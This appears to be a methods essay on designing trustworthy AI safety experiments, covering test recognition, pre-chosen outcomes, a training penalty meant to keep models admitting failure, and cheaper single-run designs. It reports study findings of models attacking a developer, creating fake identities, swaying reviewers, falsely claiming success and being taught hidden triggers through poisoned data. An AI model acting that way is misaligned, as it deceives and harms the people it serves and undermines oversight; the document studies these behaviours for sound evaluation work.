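The trial can still give a range if we assume only that recognition never causes misbehaviour. If the treated models had taken the 40 recognised scenarios for real, there would have been between 0 and 40 more cases of misbehaviour, so their rate without recognition is between 16% and 56%. The control rate of 40% lies inside that range, so the method might help, do harm or make no difference. If the treated models had recognised only five scenarios and misbehaved in the same 16, the range would be 16% to 21%, and the method would clearly help. Both ranges depend on counting recognition correctly.

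To learn more, the team has to vary how easily models can recognise the test. It could write each scenario in a realistic version and a version with obvious signs of a test, and give both to every trained model. If the method's effect shrinks in the realistic version, recognition probably accounts for some of the effect. The team should check that the realistic version lowers recognition in both arms, and that the two versions are equally tempting.

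In a similar test, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the original incident and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, each suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person or that the internet was real. With more of these additions, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but with all 16 it still attacked in all 25 attempts. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 attempts. Changing a model's answers about a scenario may therefore not change its behaviour.

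Schoen and colleagues alter the model's reasoning, which affects recognition more directly, but the model then continues from text it didn't write. It may react differently to an inserted thought than to one it reached itself.

### Choosing the tests before seeing the results

The team should choose its main outcome before it sees any results. A single test can produce several plausible outcomes, and a team that chose among them afterwards could pick the one that made its method look best. In the simulated exercises, for example, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of attempts, influenced a human reviewer in 6% and tried to deliver malicious code in 8%.

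The test scenarios should also differ from the training data. Otherwise a treated model may do well because it has learned what this kind of test looks like. In "Teaching Claude Why", training on scenarios close to the test lowered misbehaviour on that test but did not improve results on held-out audits.

Other measures are useful checks on the main one, especially if they have different weaknesses. A team might combine a program that inspects the model's actions, a judge that reads its answers, and direct questions. UK AISI used language-model graders and human review in a study with 297 scenarios. Direct questions need particularly careful wording. In the replay of the incident, six of seven models often attacked even though they answered, when asked, that this would harm real people. When the question was whether the developer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers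 and their actions.

Finally, the team should measure capability as well as safety. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning mostly referred to practical barriers, so a more skilled model with the same tendencies might have attacked. A safety method that made models worse at hacking would also lower the attack rate, even if it left those tendencies unchanged. The team can check for this by giving both arms authorised hacking tasks of similar difficulty. It can also use harmless requests to check whether the treated models have simply started refusing everything.

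A model can also look safe because an attempt ended before it could attack. Opus 4.8 reasoned for so long that 153 of its 200 attempts hit the limit on how much text it could process, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have attacked more often in longer tests. If a safety method makes models reason for longer, more of the treated arm's attempts will end early, and a judge who sees no attack will mark them as safe. The team should set the limit high enough for both arms to finish, and report how many attempts in each arm still hit it.

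## A worked case: does a training penalty keep models admitting failure?

Feng and colleagues found that 20 models trained with the same recipe each admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures on an arithmetic puzzle. To remedy this, they tested a training penalty that discourages a model from drifting away from its starting behaviour when it fails. The starting model already admitted about two thirds of its failures, so keeping the trained model close to it might preserve that behaviour.

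A developer could reward admissions of failure directly, but would have to know in advance which behaviour to protect and how to score it reliably. A penalty on drift from the starting model requires neither, though it can only preserve behaviour that the starting model already has.

### The penalty, the outcome and the control arm

The training software keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and compares the two models on every token of a failed answer. Let r be the logarithm of the token's probability under the frozen copy, minus the logarithm of its probability under the model in training. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the penalty on that token is

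0.04 × (eʳ − r − 1).

This is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. If the frozen copy gives a token a probability of 50% and the model in training gives it 25%, r is 0.69 and the expression in brackets is 0.31. The penalty applies only to answers that have the right format but don't solve the puzzle. These answers contained 57% to 60% of the tokens the 1.5-billion-weight models wrote. Feng and colleagues chose the coefficient of 0.04 before they saw any results from penalised runs.

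The outcome is again the disclosure rate. Each 1.5B model answered the same 20 puzzles 24 times, and a program searched the answers for phrases such as "unable to find" and "closest". The control arm used the same training recipe and seeds, but without the penalty.

The main comparison is between the spreads of the two arms. It uses the variability ratio (*On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio*, 2020), which is the treated arm's standard deviation divided by the control arm's. A ratio below 1 means the penalised models varied less than the control models.

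| Setting | Pairs of runs | SD of disclosure, no penalty | SD of disclosure, penalty | Ratio (interval) | Mean disclosure | Change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, arithmetic | 20 | 18.9 points | 8.9 points | 0.47 (0.24 to 0.80) | 63% → 68% | −6.0 points |
| 7B, arithmetic | 19 | 28.1 points | 9.0 points | 0.32 (0.21 to 0.43) | 32% → 80% | +6.9 points |
| 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 34.9 points | About 10 points | 0.30 (0.18 to 0.47) | Somewhat lower, possibly by chance | −8.3 points |

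The intervals are 97.5% for the arithmetic puzzle and 95% for the shortest-path task. The penalty narrowed the spread in all three settings, but it made the small models somewhat worse at the task. The 7B models solved more puzzles with the penalty, but this result comes from one model on one task, so it doesn't show that the harm disappears as models grow.

The size of the rise in the 7B mean depends partly on the detector. With a broader detector that also counts paraphrased admissions, the means are 52% in the control arm and 84% in the penalised arm, so the rise shrinks from 48 points to 32. The keyword program had apparently missed many more admissions in the control arm than in the penalised one. The ratio of the spreads barely changes, from 0.32 to 0.30.

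Feng and colleagues also separated answers that end in a wrong result without comment from answers that falsely claim success. The false claims are probably worse for anyone relying on the model. At 7B, the penalty cut false claims from 27% of failures to 14%, but at 1.5B they stayed at 18%.

### What a comparison of means would miss

In the 1.5B arithmetic runs, the penalty halved the spread. Mean disclosure rose by about 6 points, with a standard error of nearly 5, so comparing only the means would have shown no detectable effect.

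If the penalty changed every run by the same amount, the two arms would have the same spread (Ding, Feller and Miratrix, *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, 2014). *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) notes that when treated outcomes vary less than untreated ones, the effect is negatively correlated with the untreated outcome. So the penalty tends to raise disclosure in runs that would otherwise have ended low, and to lower it, or raise it less, in runs that would have ended high. The increases and decreases can cancel in the average. *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) describes the same problem in experiments on groups of users, and treats the difference in log variances as a separate outcome.

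The spread matters for safety because people use a particular model, not the average of 20. Suppose a developer wants a model that admits at least half its failures, and both recipes average 65%. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about 21% of runs would fall below 50% with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, compared with about 5% with one of 8.9 points.

For example, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained a detector of false answers 59 times using the same recipe, and set 0.70 as the minimum acceptable accuracy. The mean accuracy was 0.884, but 12 of the 59 models fell below the minimum, several of them close to guessing. Among 27 recipes with a mean accuracy above the minimum, 15 produced a failing model in more than one run in ten.

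A narrow spread isn't always an improvement, though, because the models may all behave badly. When Feng and colleagues continued three unpenalised 1.5B runs to step 600, the models admitted 3.9%, 0% and 0% of their failures by the keyword measure. Narrowing can also remove the best models along with the worst. By a separate classification of how answers ended, the 1.5B models' admission rates ranged from 37% to 91% without the penalty and from 49% to 83% with it. A developer who can train many models, test them all and release the best might prefer the wider range, but this only works for behaviour that somebody thought to test.

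### Controls trained earlier

The control runs already existed when Feng and colleagues trained the penalised ones. Medical researchers have the same problem in platform trials, where new treatments join a trial already under way. Patients who entered the control group before a treatment joined are called non-concurrent controls for that treatment. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2024) explains that using them can bias the comparison if outcomes drift over time, for instance because ordinary care improves. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021) accepts simply pooling old and new controls only when conditions are stable enough for both to have the same distribution of outcomes.

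A hospital has to argue for that stability because it can't treat its earlier patients again, but Feng and colleagues could check it by retraining their earlier models. They ran the 1.5B controls through the new software with the penalty's coefficient set to zero, and the weights matched the old ones byte for byte in all 20 runs at step 150 and in all 14 that they could compare at step 300. A fresh control arm would have given the same models, so this objection has almost no force at 1.5B. At 7B they replayed only three checkpoints, all of which matched, so the evidence there is weaker, though still better than a hospital could offer.

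Old controls carry another risk, which replay doesn't address. If a team tests a remedy because a set of runs varied alarmingly, and some of that variation was luck, the next set will probably vary less even if the remedy does nothing. There is good evidence against this explanation here. A separate set of 20 unpenalised 1.5B runs, from a different starting model, had a standard deviation of 22 points, and the controls in the comparison were, if anything, slightly less variable.

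### Matched seeds without a draw

The penalty was not randomly assigned to runs. This probably introduces little bias, because every seed appears once in each arm, so the choice of seeds couldn't favour either, and the exact replays show that the change of date and software didn't affect the controls. Without random assignment, however, there is no basis for an exact randomisation test over launch slots, so the intervals come from resampling the pairs 20,000 times. With only 20 pairs, these intervals are approximate, though a ratio of 0.47 leaves some room for error.

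The choice of puzzles is a bigger methodological concern than the choice of seeds. The 20 test puzzles were all ones that the starting model had failed and admitted failing. A penalty that holds a model to its starting behaviour may look especially good on those puzzles. Feng and colleagues found just as wide a spread when they tested unpenalised models on 80 other puzzles, so the selection didn't cause the wide spread. But this doesn't show whether the penalty narrows the spread as much on the other puzzles.

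### Eight more pairs after eleven

At 7B parameters, Feng and colleagues analysed 11 pairs, then specified the other eight eligible pairs before running them with the same settings. Adding runs after seeing a result can raise the false alarm rate. A team that tests at the 5% level after 11 pairs and again after 19 will get a false alarm about 8% of the time when there is no real effect. Choi and colleagues recommend dividing the permitted false alarm rate among the planned analyses before the first run.

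Extending an experiment is riskiest when the first result is disappointing and the team keeps going until it improves. Here the first 11 pairs had already shown an effect (ratio 0.26, interval 0.04 to 0.70), which could have disappeared when more pairs were added. The eight new pairs alone gave a ratio of 0.36 (interval 0.17 to 0.73).

In each set alone, removing any one of four particular pairs would widen the interval enough to include no effect. Removing any single pair from the combined data would not. The eight new pairs still give the cleaner estimate, because the decision to extend the trial didn't depend on them. Extending the trial weakens the conclusion very little.

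### The comparison at equal task success

A more mundane possible explanation for the 1.5B result is that the penalty narrowed the spread in disclosure rates by leaving the models less trained. These rates spread out as training continues, and the penalised models learned to solve fewer puzzles.

Feng and colleagues matched the penalised models at step 300 to the unpenalised checkpoint with the closest average solve rate, which was step 150. The standard deviation at that checkpoint was 13.9 points, halfway between 18.9 and 8.9, so slower learning could account for half of the narrowing.

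They made this comparison after seeing the results, and it holds constant something that the penalty changes. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that holding such a variable constant can bias an estimate in either direction and by any amount. They found the practice in 35 of 75 experiments published in leading political science journals. Feng's version is milder than most, because it keeps every run and changes only the checkpoint. But the step-150 models had trained for half as many steps, which gave chance less opportunity to make them differ from one another. If that spread depends on the number of steps, the comparison understates the penalty's effect. If the penalty lowers the solve rate without slowing learning in general, step 150 may be the wrong checkpoint.

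The remaining difference, a fall from 13.9 to 8.9, is also uncertain. The ratio is 0.64, with a rough 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.1 from 20 runs per arm. So at 1.5B we know that the penalty narrows the spread after 300 steps, but not whether it does more than slow the models down. The 7B runs are better evidence of this, because the penalised models solved more puzzles and still had a third of the spread.

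Another experiment suggests that the penalty's benefit and drawback are hard to separate. When Feng and colleagues penalised only the reasoning in failed answers, the ratio was 0.49 and the solve rate fell by 6.4 points, much as with the full penalty. Penalising only the text after the last attempt had no detectable effect on the spread, but that text contains just 4% of the tokens, so the penalty may have been too weak to matter.

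### Branching from shared states

A tighter comparison starts both arms from the same partly trained model. Feng and colleagues took ten models saved at step 150 of penalised runs. They continued training each one eight times, four with the penalty on and four with it off, varying the random numbers used to sample later answers.

Keeping the penalty on reduced the typical standard deviation among continuations of one state from 13.8 points to 6.5 (ratio 0.47, interval 0.29 to 0.78). The spread was lower in eight of the ten states. Mean disclosure hardly differed (68.3% with the penalty on and 65.8% with it off), while the solve rate was 4 points lower with it on. Because both sets of continuations began from identical states, differences in earlier training can't explain the result. However, the comparison only tests whether to keep a penalty that has already shaped half of the training.

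They also introduced the penalty late, at step 150, in eight runs that had trained without it until then. The ratio was 0.60, with an interval of 0.33 to 1.09, so this experiment doesn't establish any narrowing. Feng and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model's training history. They may be right, but getting a clear result in only one of the two experiments doesn't show that the effects differ. The intervals overlap heavily, and the gap between 0.47 and 0.60 could easily be chance.

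### A protocol for a randomised repeat

A repeat should test whether the penalty has any effect beyond slowing learning. This requires a third arm that learns more slowly for another reason, such as a lower learning rate. The repeat should also use several starting models, since all 20 of the 1.5B arithmetic pairs began from the same one.

The number of runs needed depends on how precisely the trial can estimate a ratio of spreads. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about √(1/(n − 1)) with n runs per arm. That is 0.23 for 20 runs per arm, but the published 1.5B interval implies about 0.27. With 32 runs per arm, divided among four starting models, and the same allowance for irregular outcomes, the standard error is about 0.22. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.54, roughly a halving of the spread.

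| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the penalty reduce the spread of disclosure rates after 300 steps of training on the arithmetic puzzle? |
| Arms | (1) Penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. (2) The same software with a coefficient of zero. (3) A coefficient of zero and a lower learning rate, chosen in a pilot with other seeds so that the solve rate matches arm 1. |
| Starting models | Four, made by repeating the initial fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B with new seeds. |
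| Runs | 32 per arm, 96 in total, each with a fresh seed. |
| Blocks | 16 blocks of six runs, four blocks for each starting model. Runs in a block share a GPU type and launch week. A script randomly assigns two to each arm. |
| Main outcome | The log ratio of the standard deviations of disclosure in arms 1 and 2, calculated around each starting model's own average in each arm. |
| Measurement | 200 new puzzles, not selected by how any model answered them. One fixed detector for all arms, with people checking a sample of answers from every run without knowing its arm. |
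| Other outcomes | Mean disclosure, solve rate, false claims of success, and the number of models that admit less than half their failures. |
| Main analysis | A randomisation test that relabels runs within blocks. Subtract a possible average effect from the penalised runs before relabelling, repeat for every value in a 99.9% interval for that effect, and add 0.001 to the largest p-value. |
| Second analysis | The same test on arms 1 and 3, only if the main result is significant at 5%. |
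| Failed runs | Resume crashes from the last checkpoint with identical settings. Keep collapsed models in the analysis and count their unreadable answers as failures without an admission. |
| Stopping rule | Finish all 96 runs before anyone sees an outcome by arm. Treat any later runs as a new trial and report both. |

The main analysis uses a method that Ding and colleagues designed so that a change in the average can't be mistaken for a change in spread. They warn against the standard F test for comparing variances, which can give badly wrong results when outcomes don't follow a bell curve.

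A developer can use the count of models below the bar more directly than a ratio. If none of the 32 penalised models misses the bar, the method of Choi and colleagues lets the developer be 90% confident that fewer than 7% of runs from these starting models would miss it. One miss raises that limit to about 12%. The original 20 penalised runs could not have shown a failure rate below 10% at this confidence, even if none had missed the bar, because that takes at least 22 runs.

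## What can be learned when full training runs cannot be repeated

A team can realistically repeat a small fine-tuning run 96 times, but few could afford to repeat a large pretraining run even twice. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a safety method that acts during pretraining, with one run per arm. They asked whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how the finished model behaves as an AI assistant. Each of their four main models has 6.9 billion weights and took about 20,000 hours of computation on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip.

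Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions. Each question describes a scenario and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the AI instead of its developers. The ideas for 2,671 questions came from articles and podcasts, and for these they generated millions of documents about AIs in similar scenarios. One arm was trained on documents in which the AIs behave well, and another on documents in which they behave badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text in those two arms. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

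| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The main result is the fall from 45% to 9%. Tice and colleagues calculated its error bars over eight versions of the prompt (four wordings, each with the two answers in both orders), so the error bars reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs.

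Results can vary much more between training runs than between repeated tests of the same model. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that testing one checkpoint twice changed a measure of stereotyped answers by 0.013 percentage points. When the training was repeated with three seeds, the measure rose each time, but the increase ranged from 0.57 to 1.24 points.

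Tice and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to train with several seeds, and cite evidence, including PolyPythias, that training is "surprisingly stable across seeds". They also report results from checkpoints throughout midtraining. This helps to rule out a brief fluctuation at the end of training as the explanation, but checkpoints from one run cannot show how much results would vary between runs.

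### How steady training would have to be

If both arms have the same standard deviation (SD) between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of SD × √2. A gap of 36 points exceeds 1.96 standard errors only if

SD < 0.36 / (1.96 × √2) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points. The study's smaller effects need much steadier training.

| Change from ordinary web text | Gap on article questions | SD must be below |
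|---|---|---|
| Adding documents about well-behaved AIs | 36 points | 13 points |
| Removing discussion of AI | 14 points | 5 points |
| Adding documents about badly behaved AIs | 6 points | 2 points |

Each arm has only one model, so we can't estimate the standard deviation between runs from the experiment, and a randomisation test on the two runs always gives a two-sided p-value of 1.

Small gaps between single runs are easy to over-interpret. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry to a research competition, reports fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on four amounts of data. With one run at each amount, the model appeared to improve steadily with more data, its error rate falling from 4.9% to 3.5%. When the team trained three new seeds at each amount, the average error rates all lay between 3.97% and 4.07%.

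Stable capability scores do not show that the SD for misaligned choices is below 13 points. In a typical check, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of pretraining three times for a 1.6-billion-weight model, using different data each time. The average score on ten tests had an SD of only 0.1 points. But the repeats shared the first 90% of their training, averaging over ten tests smoothed out some of the differences, and all ten tests measure knowledge or reasoning. Web text teaches those skills fairly consistently, but it contains conflicting examples of how an AI would act if its developers tried to shut it down.

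Using the SD of another behaviour doesn't work either. Feng and colleagues found an SD of 18.9 points for admitting failure, which would make a 36-point gap only 1.3 standard errors. But their figure comes from reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle, so there is no good reason to expect the same spread here.

The two arms may not have the same SD. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that, across 72 pretraining runs, mixing synthetic text into the web text cut the SD between seeds by up to a factor of 2.5. The documents about well-behaved AIs might similarly make behaviour more consistent. If the SD were 5 points with those documents, the gap would remain significant unless the SD without them exceeded 18 points.

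The calculation also assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve, but one of Choi and colleagues' recipes produced a large group of successful runs and a smaller group of failed ones. Suppose the documents have no effect, and nine runs in ten make misaligned choices 9% of the time while the tenth does so 45% of the time. The SD is then 10.8 points, which is below the limit of 13, but the two runs will still differ by 36 points in 18% of experiments.

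### Content, timing and luck

The study's additional models provide better evidence than any standard deviation taken from another study. Tice and colleagues made two models by adding the documents late, either during midtraining or in a short stage after it. Both started from the ordinary model's pretraining checkpoint. Before post-training, they made misaligned choices less often than the model that had the documents throughout training. Another model, trained on the documents but with other text about AI removed, did about as well as the model given the documents without that removal.

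Each of the four models that received the documents about well-behaved AIs made fewer misaligned choices than any of the other three in the table above. If the documents did nothing and the seven results were independent, this ordering would happen by chance one time in 35. That figure is only a rough guide, because nobody planned the comparison and some of the models share their pretraining. Still, a single lucky run no longer plausibly explains the large fall in misaligned choices, although the exact size of the fall remains uncertain.

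Readers of an early version asked whether the content of the documents mattered or their place in the order of training, and the late additions also help answer this. After identical post-training, the model that received the documents throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time. The model that received them only in the short final stage, which used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, did so 15.2% of the time. The documents therefore don't have to be present from the start, but a 2-point gap between single runs can't show which timing is better.

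In the original comparison, the control and the runs with documents throughout also differed in the order of their pretraining data, because the control was a checkpoint from an earlier project and the other runs used a new shuffle. The runs that added documents late avoid this problem because they share the control's pretraining.

The arm trained on synthetic text about badly behaved AIs serves as a matched control, because its text differed mainly in having the opposite content. Its rate of misaligned choices rose, so adding synthetic text about AI is not enough by itself to produce the improvement.

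A team could repeat the final stage many times. It covers 1 billion tokens, against about 550 billion for the whole of base training, so it takes roughly 40 H100 hours if each token needs the same compute. Twenty runs with the documents and twenty with neutral text would take about 1,600 H100 hours, less than a tenth of one full run. This would be a randomised trial of adding the documents late, though only to one pretrained model. It would also measure the SD between such runs for the behaviour that matters.

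### Four cheaper designs

Training only that final stage, instead of the whole model, is one of several ways to approximate an experiment that would take too much computation for anyone to run. König and colleagues compare the main ones and argue that each saves computation by relying on an extra assumption.

| Design | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | Trains many small models with and without the method | The effect may change with size |
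| Fine-tuning in place of pretraining | Adds the data to a model that has finished pretraining | Late training may have a different effect |
| Data on released models | Compares models that other people have trained | The models differ in many other ways |
| Many small experiments in one run | Treats some documents or topics and leaves others alone | Treating one can affect the others |

Researchers can train small models enough times to run a properly randomised trial. The results sometimes predict those of larger models very well. König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-weight model whose performance its developers predicted from runs using a thousandth of the computation. But most successful predictions concern the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. Some behaviours appear only above a certain size, so researchers cannot observe them in smaller models, however many they train.

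In Baines and colleagues' experiments with the shipping Charter, midtraining on up to 50 million tokens didn't affect the behaviour of a 4-billion-weight Gemma model, although it did steer larger models. A large trial on the small model could have correctly found no effect there and led a developer to abandon a method that works on larger models.

Researchers can fine-tune a model of the intended size instead of repeating pretraining, but this changes the treatment being tested. In "Alignment Pretraining", adding documents late in training had a larger effect on the base model than including them throughout. A developer who tested only late training to save compute would therefore have overestimated the effect of including them throughout.

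Changing the method of later training can matter even more. Baines and colleagues compared a Charter-trained Gemma model with a control after further training on ambiguous examples. With supervised fine-tuning, the Charter model chose the Charter's crew 34 points more often than the control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. Researchers who tested only with fine-tuning because it was simpler would have missed most of the weakening that later training can cause.

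An outcome that is easy to measure can mislead in the same way as a treatment that is easy to apply. A few fine-tuning examples were enough to make one Charter-trained model favour the cheapest crew. In ordinary conversation, however, that model and the unaffected one discussed and endorsed the Charter about equally, so asking them about their principles would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

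Using data on released models requires no new training, but it brings back the problems of comparing a released model with its base. König and colleagues point out that newer models differ from older ones in both architecture and training data, and that the training data increasingly resemble the tasks in popular tests. Higher scores attributed to a new architecture may therefore be due to the data. Many developers also do not disclose their training data. Including more companies' models increases the sample, but it also averages over training recipes in which the method may have different effects.

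Experiments inside a single run avoid many of these differences, because the treated and untreated items share the same model, hardware and training history. They also let researchers use random assignment again, by randomising documents or topics instead of training runs.

### A coin flip for each example

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, developed this design to check claims of differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's data can influence a trained model. Earlier checks trained a model hundreds of times with and without a particular example. Steinke and colleagues train once:

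1. Choose a set of examples that the experiment can include or leave out. Privacy researchers call them canaries.
2. Flip a fair coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training data.
3. Train one model on the chosen canaries and all the ordinary data.
4. Give every canary a score that should be higher if the model trained on it, for instance based on how well the model predicts it.
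5. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were in the training data and those with the lowest were not. Make no guess about the rest.
6. Compare the guesses with the coin flips.

The strength of the privacy guarantee is a number called ε, and smaller values mean more privacy. In the simplest version of the guarantee, the probability of guessing a coin flip correctly is at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

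This is 50% when ε is 0, no better than chance, and 73% when ε is 1. If 90 out of 100 guesses are correct, the researcher can be 95% confident that ε is at least about 1.6. In a test on an image classifier, Steinke and colleagues showed that ε was at least 1.8, while the theory guaranteed that it was at most 4.

Because the coin flips are independent, many canaries in one run can provide almost as much evidence as many separate runs. However, the canaries all affect the same weights, so their effects can mix. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose an algorithm reports only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Adding or removing any one canary changes the report, so each has the largest possible effect. But someone who doesn't know the other coin flips can do no better than chance at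 guessing whether a particular canary was included.

Interference can therefore make this audit miss a privacy leak, but it can't make the audit report a false one, because Steinke and colleagues proved that their lower limit on ε remains valid even when the canaries interact. Most experiments inside a run have no comparable proof that interference can't produce a false result.

Keinan and colleagues' second example is an algorithm that usually outputs nothing but occasionally publishes its entire input. It will look safe in most single runs, and adding more canaries doesn't help because they all share the same run. A training recipe that occasionally produces a dangerous model poses the same problem.

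### Ten experiments in one pretraining run

Researchers can use a single training run to study several different questions. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into one pretraining run of a 1.5-billion-weight model, changing only 1.8% of its 210 billion training tokens. In one experiment, they added the answers to questions from standard tests. Repeating the answers four times raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, while repeating them 144 times raised it by 19 points. Other experiments inserted fictional facts or taught the model to reveal its prompt whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

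Ten experiments can share one training run only if each experiment's outcome has the same distribution whether or not the other nine are present. Bordt and Pawelczyk check this before the main run. For each experiment, they briefly train an existing checkpoint on that experiment's data and measure the outcomes of all ten. If the experiments are independent, each should change its own outcome and leave the others almost unchanged. They then do a final short run with all ten together.

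The check can detect interference between experiments. Training on the answers to one science test, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on a harder one, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points. Bordt and Pawelczyk found no significant interference between their ten experiments. That is encouraging, but a short continuation from one checkpoint could miss interactions that take longer to develop. They recommend the design for outcomes that respond strongly to small changes in the data, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour.

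### Memorisation without new training

Researchers can sometimes use the order of an existing run's training data to estimate causal effects without repeating the run. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) define memorisation as the effect that training on a passage has on the model's ability to predict it. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints and a known order of training data.

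Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how predictions changed for passages the model trained on and for passages it didn't:

memorisation = (change for trained passages) − (change for untrained passages).

Suppose a model's average log-probability for some passages is −100 just before it trains on them and −90 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, its average for passages it has not trained on rises from −102 to −97, because the model is getting better at predicting text in general. Subtracting this general improvement gives a memorisation estimate of 10 − 5 = 5. Comparing only the later figures would give 7, because the first set of passages was already 2 points easier to predict before the model trained on it.

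The method needs two assumptions. "Parallel trends" means that the model would have improved by the same amount on both groups if it had trained on neither. "No anticipation" means that training on a passage has no effect before that training happens. Lesci and colleagues applied the method to about 16,300 passages and 96 checkpoints for each model. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, and passages from late in training were the most strongly memorised at the end.

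Subtracting the change for untrained passages removes everything the model learned that helps it predict text in general, including anything general it learned from the treated passages. This suits a study of memorisation but is usually a serious fault in a study of safety training.

### When safety training spreads

Suppose a developer lists 20 topics on which users make dangerous requests and randomly chooses ten for refusal training. After one run, the model refuses 90% of requests on the treated topics and 70% on the untreated ones. Without any refusal training, it would have refused 40% of requests in both groups.

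The training raised refusals from 40% to 90% on the treated topics and from 40% to 70% on the other ten. Comparing the two groups within the run gives a difference of 20 percentage points, not the full 50-point increase on the treated topics, because the subtraction removes the 30-point gain that both groups share. Adding more topics would make the estimate of 20 points more precise but would not bring it closer to 50. Difference-in-differences also gives 20, since (90 − 40) − (70 − 40) = 20.

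Safety training is meant to spread beyond the topics it covers, because no developer can list every dangerous request in advance. This design can therefore rank methods in the wrong order. The three methods below have the same effect on the treated topics.

| How far the training spreads | Refusals, treated topics | Refusals, untreated topics | Refusals without training | Difference within the run |
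|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 90% | 40% | 40% | 50 points |
| Partly | 90% | 70% | 40% | 20 points |
| Completely | 90% | 90% | 40% | 0 points |

The method that teaches the model only the listed topics looks best, and the one that teaches a general habit of refusing looks useless.

The results in "Alignment Pretraining" have nearly this pattern. The documents about well-behaved AIs matched the article questions but not the textbook questions, yet misaligned choices fell by 36 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions. Using the textbook questions as an untreated group would have given an estimated effect of only 2 points. Comparing the treated model with a separate control model showed the full drop, so even one full control run can reveal effects that we could not detect by asking the treated model thousands more questions.

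Training can also make untreated behaviour worse. Baines and colleagues invented a dialect of Python and described its unusual rules in midtraining documents. They then fine-tuned models on examples of four of the rules. The models followed those four more often, but followed four others less often than before. Comparing the two groups of rules would have exaggerated the benefit, so a developer can't assume that the difference within a run is a lower limit on the method's effect.

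If ten of 20 topics are chosen at random for training, a single run can still give strong evidence that the training affected that model's refusals. The topics could have been chosen in 184,756 ways, which is enough for a randomisation test. But a difference near zero between the trained and untrained topics could mean that the training did nothing or that its effect spread to all 20. The result also applies to only one run of the training recipe.

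### Safety questions that suit a single run

The design works best when each item is expected to affect only its own result, as with memorisation of dangerous text. A developer could write 1,000 harmless passages in the style of laboratory instructions, randomly assign each to appear 0, 1, 4 or 16 times in the training data, and test which ones the finished model can recite. This would help show how many copies a data filter can miss before the model memorises a passage. It would not show whether the model had learned to design a dangerous experiment, because that skill could come from many documents together.

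Hidden triggers could also be studied this way. An attacker who can add documents to the training data may teach a model to misbehave when it encounters a particular phrase. A developer could create many nonsense phrases, randomly vary how many documents teach each one, and measure how often each trigger works. A short trial with a few phrases should come first, to check whether learning one trigger makes the next easier to learn.

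Developers can also use this design to test whether they can remove particular facts from a model. A developer could train a model on 200 invented facts, choose 100 at random for removal, and compare how well the model recalls the two groups afterwards. A large difference would show that the removal was targeted. If the model forgot both groups, the developer would need an untreated copy to measure the damage.
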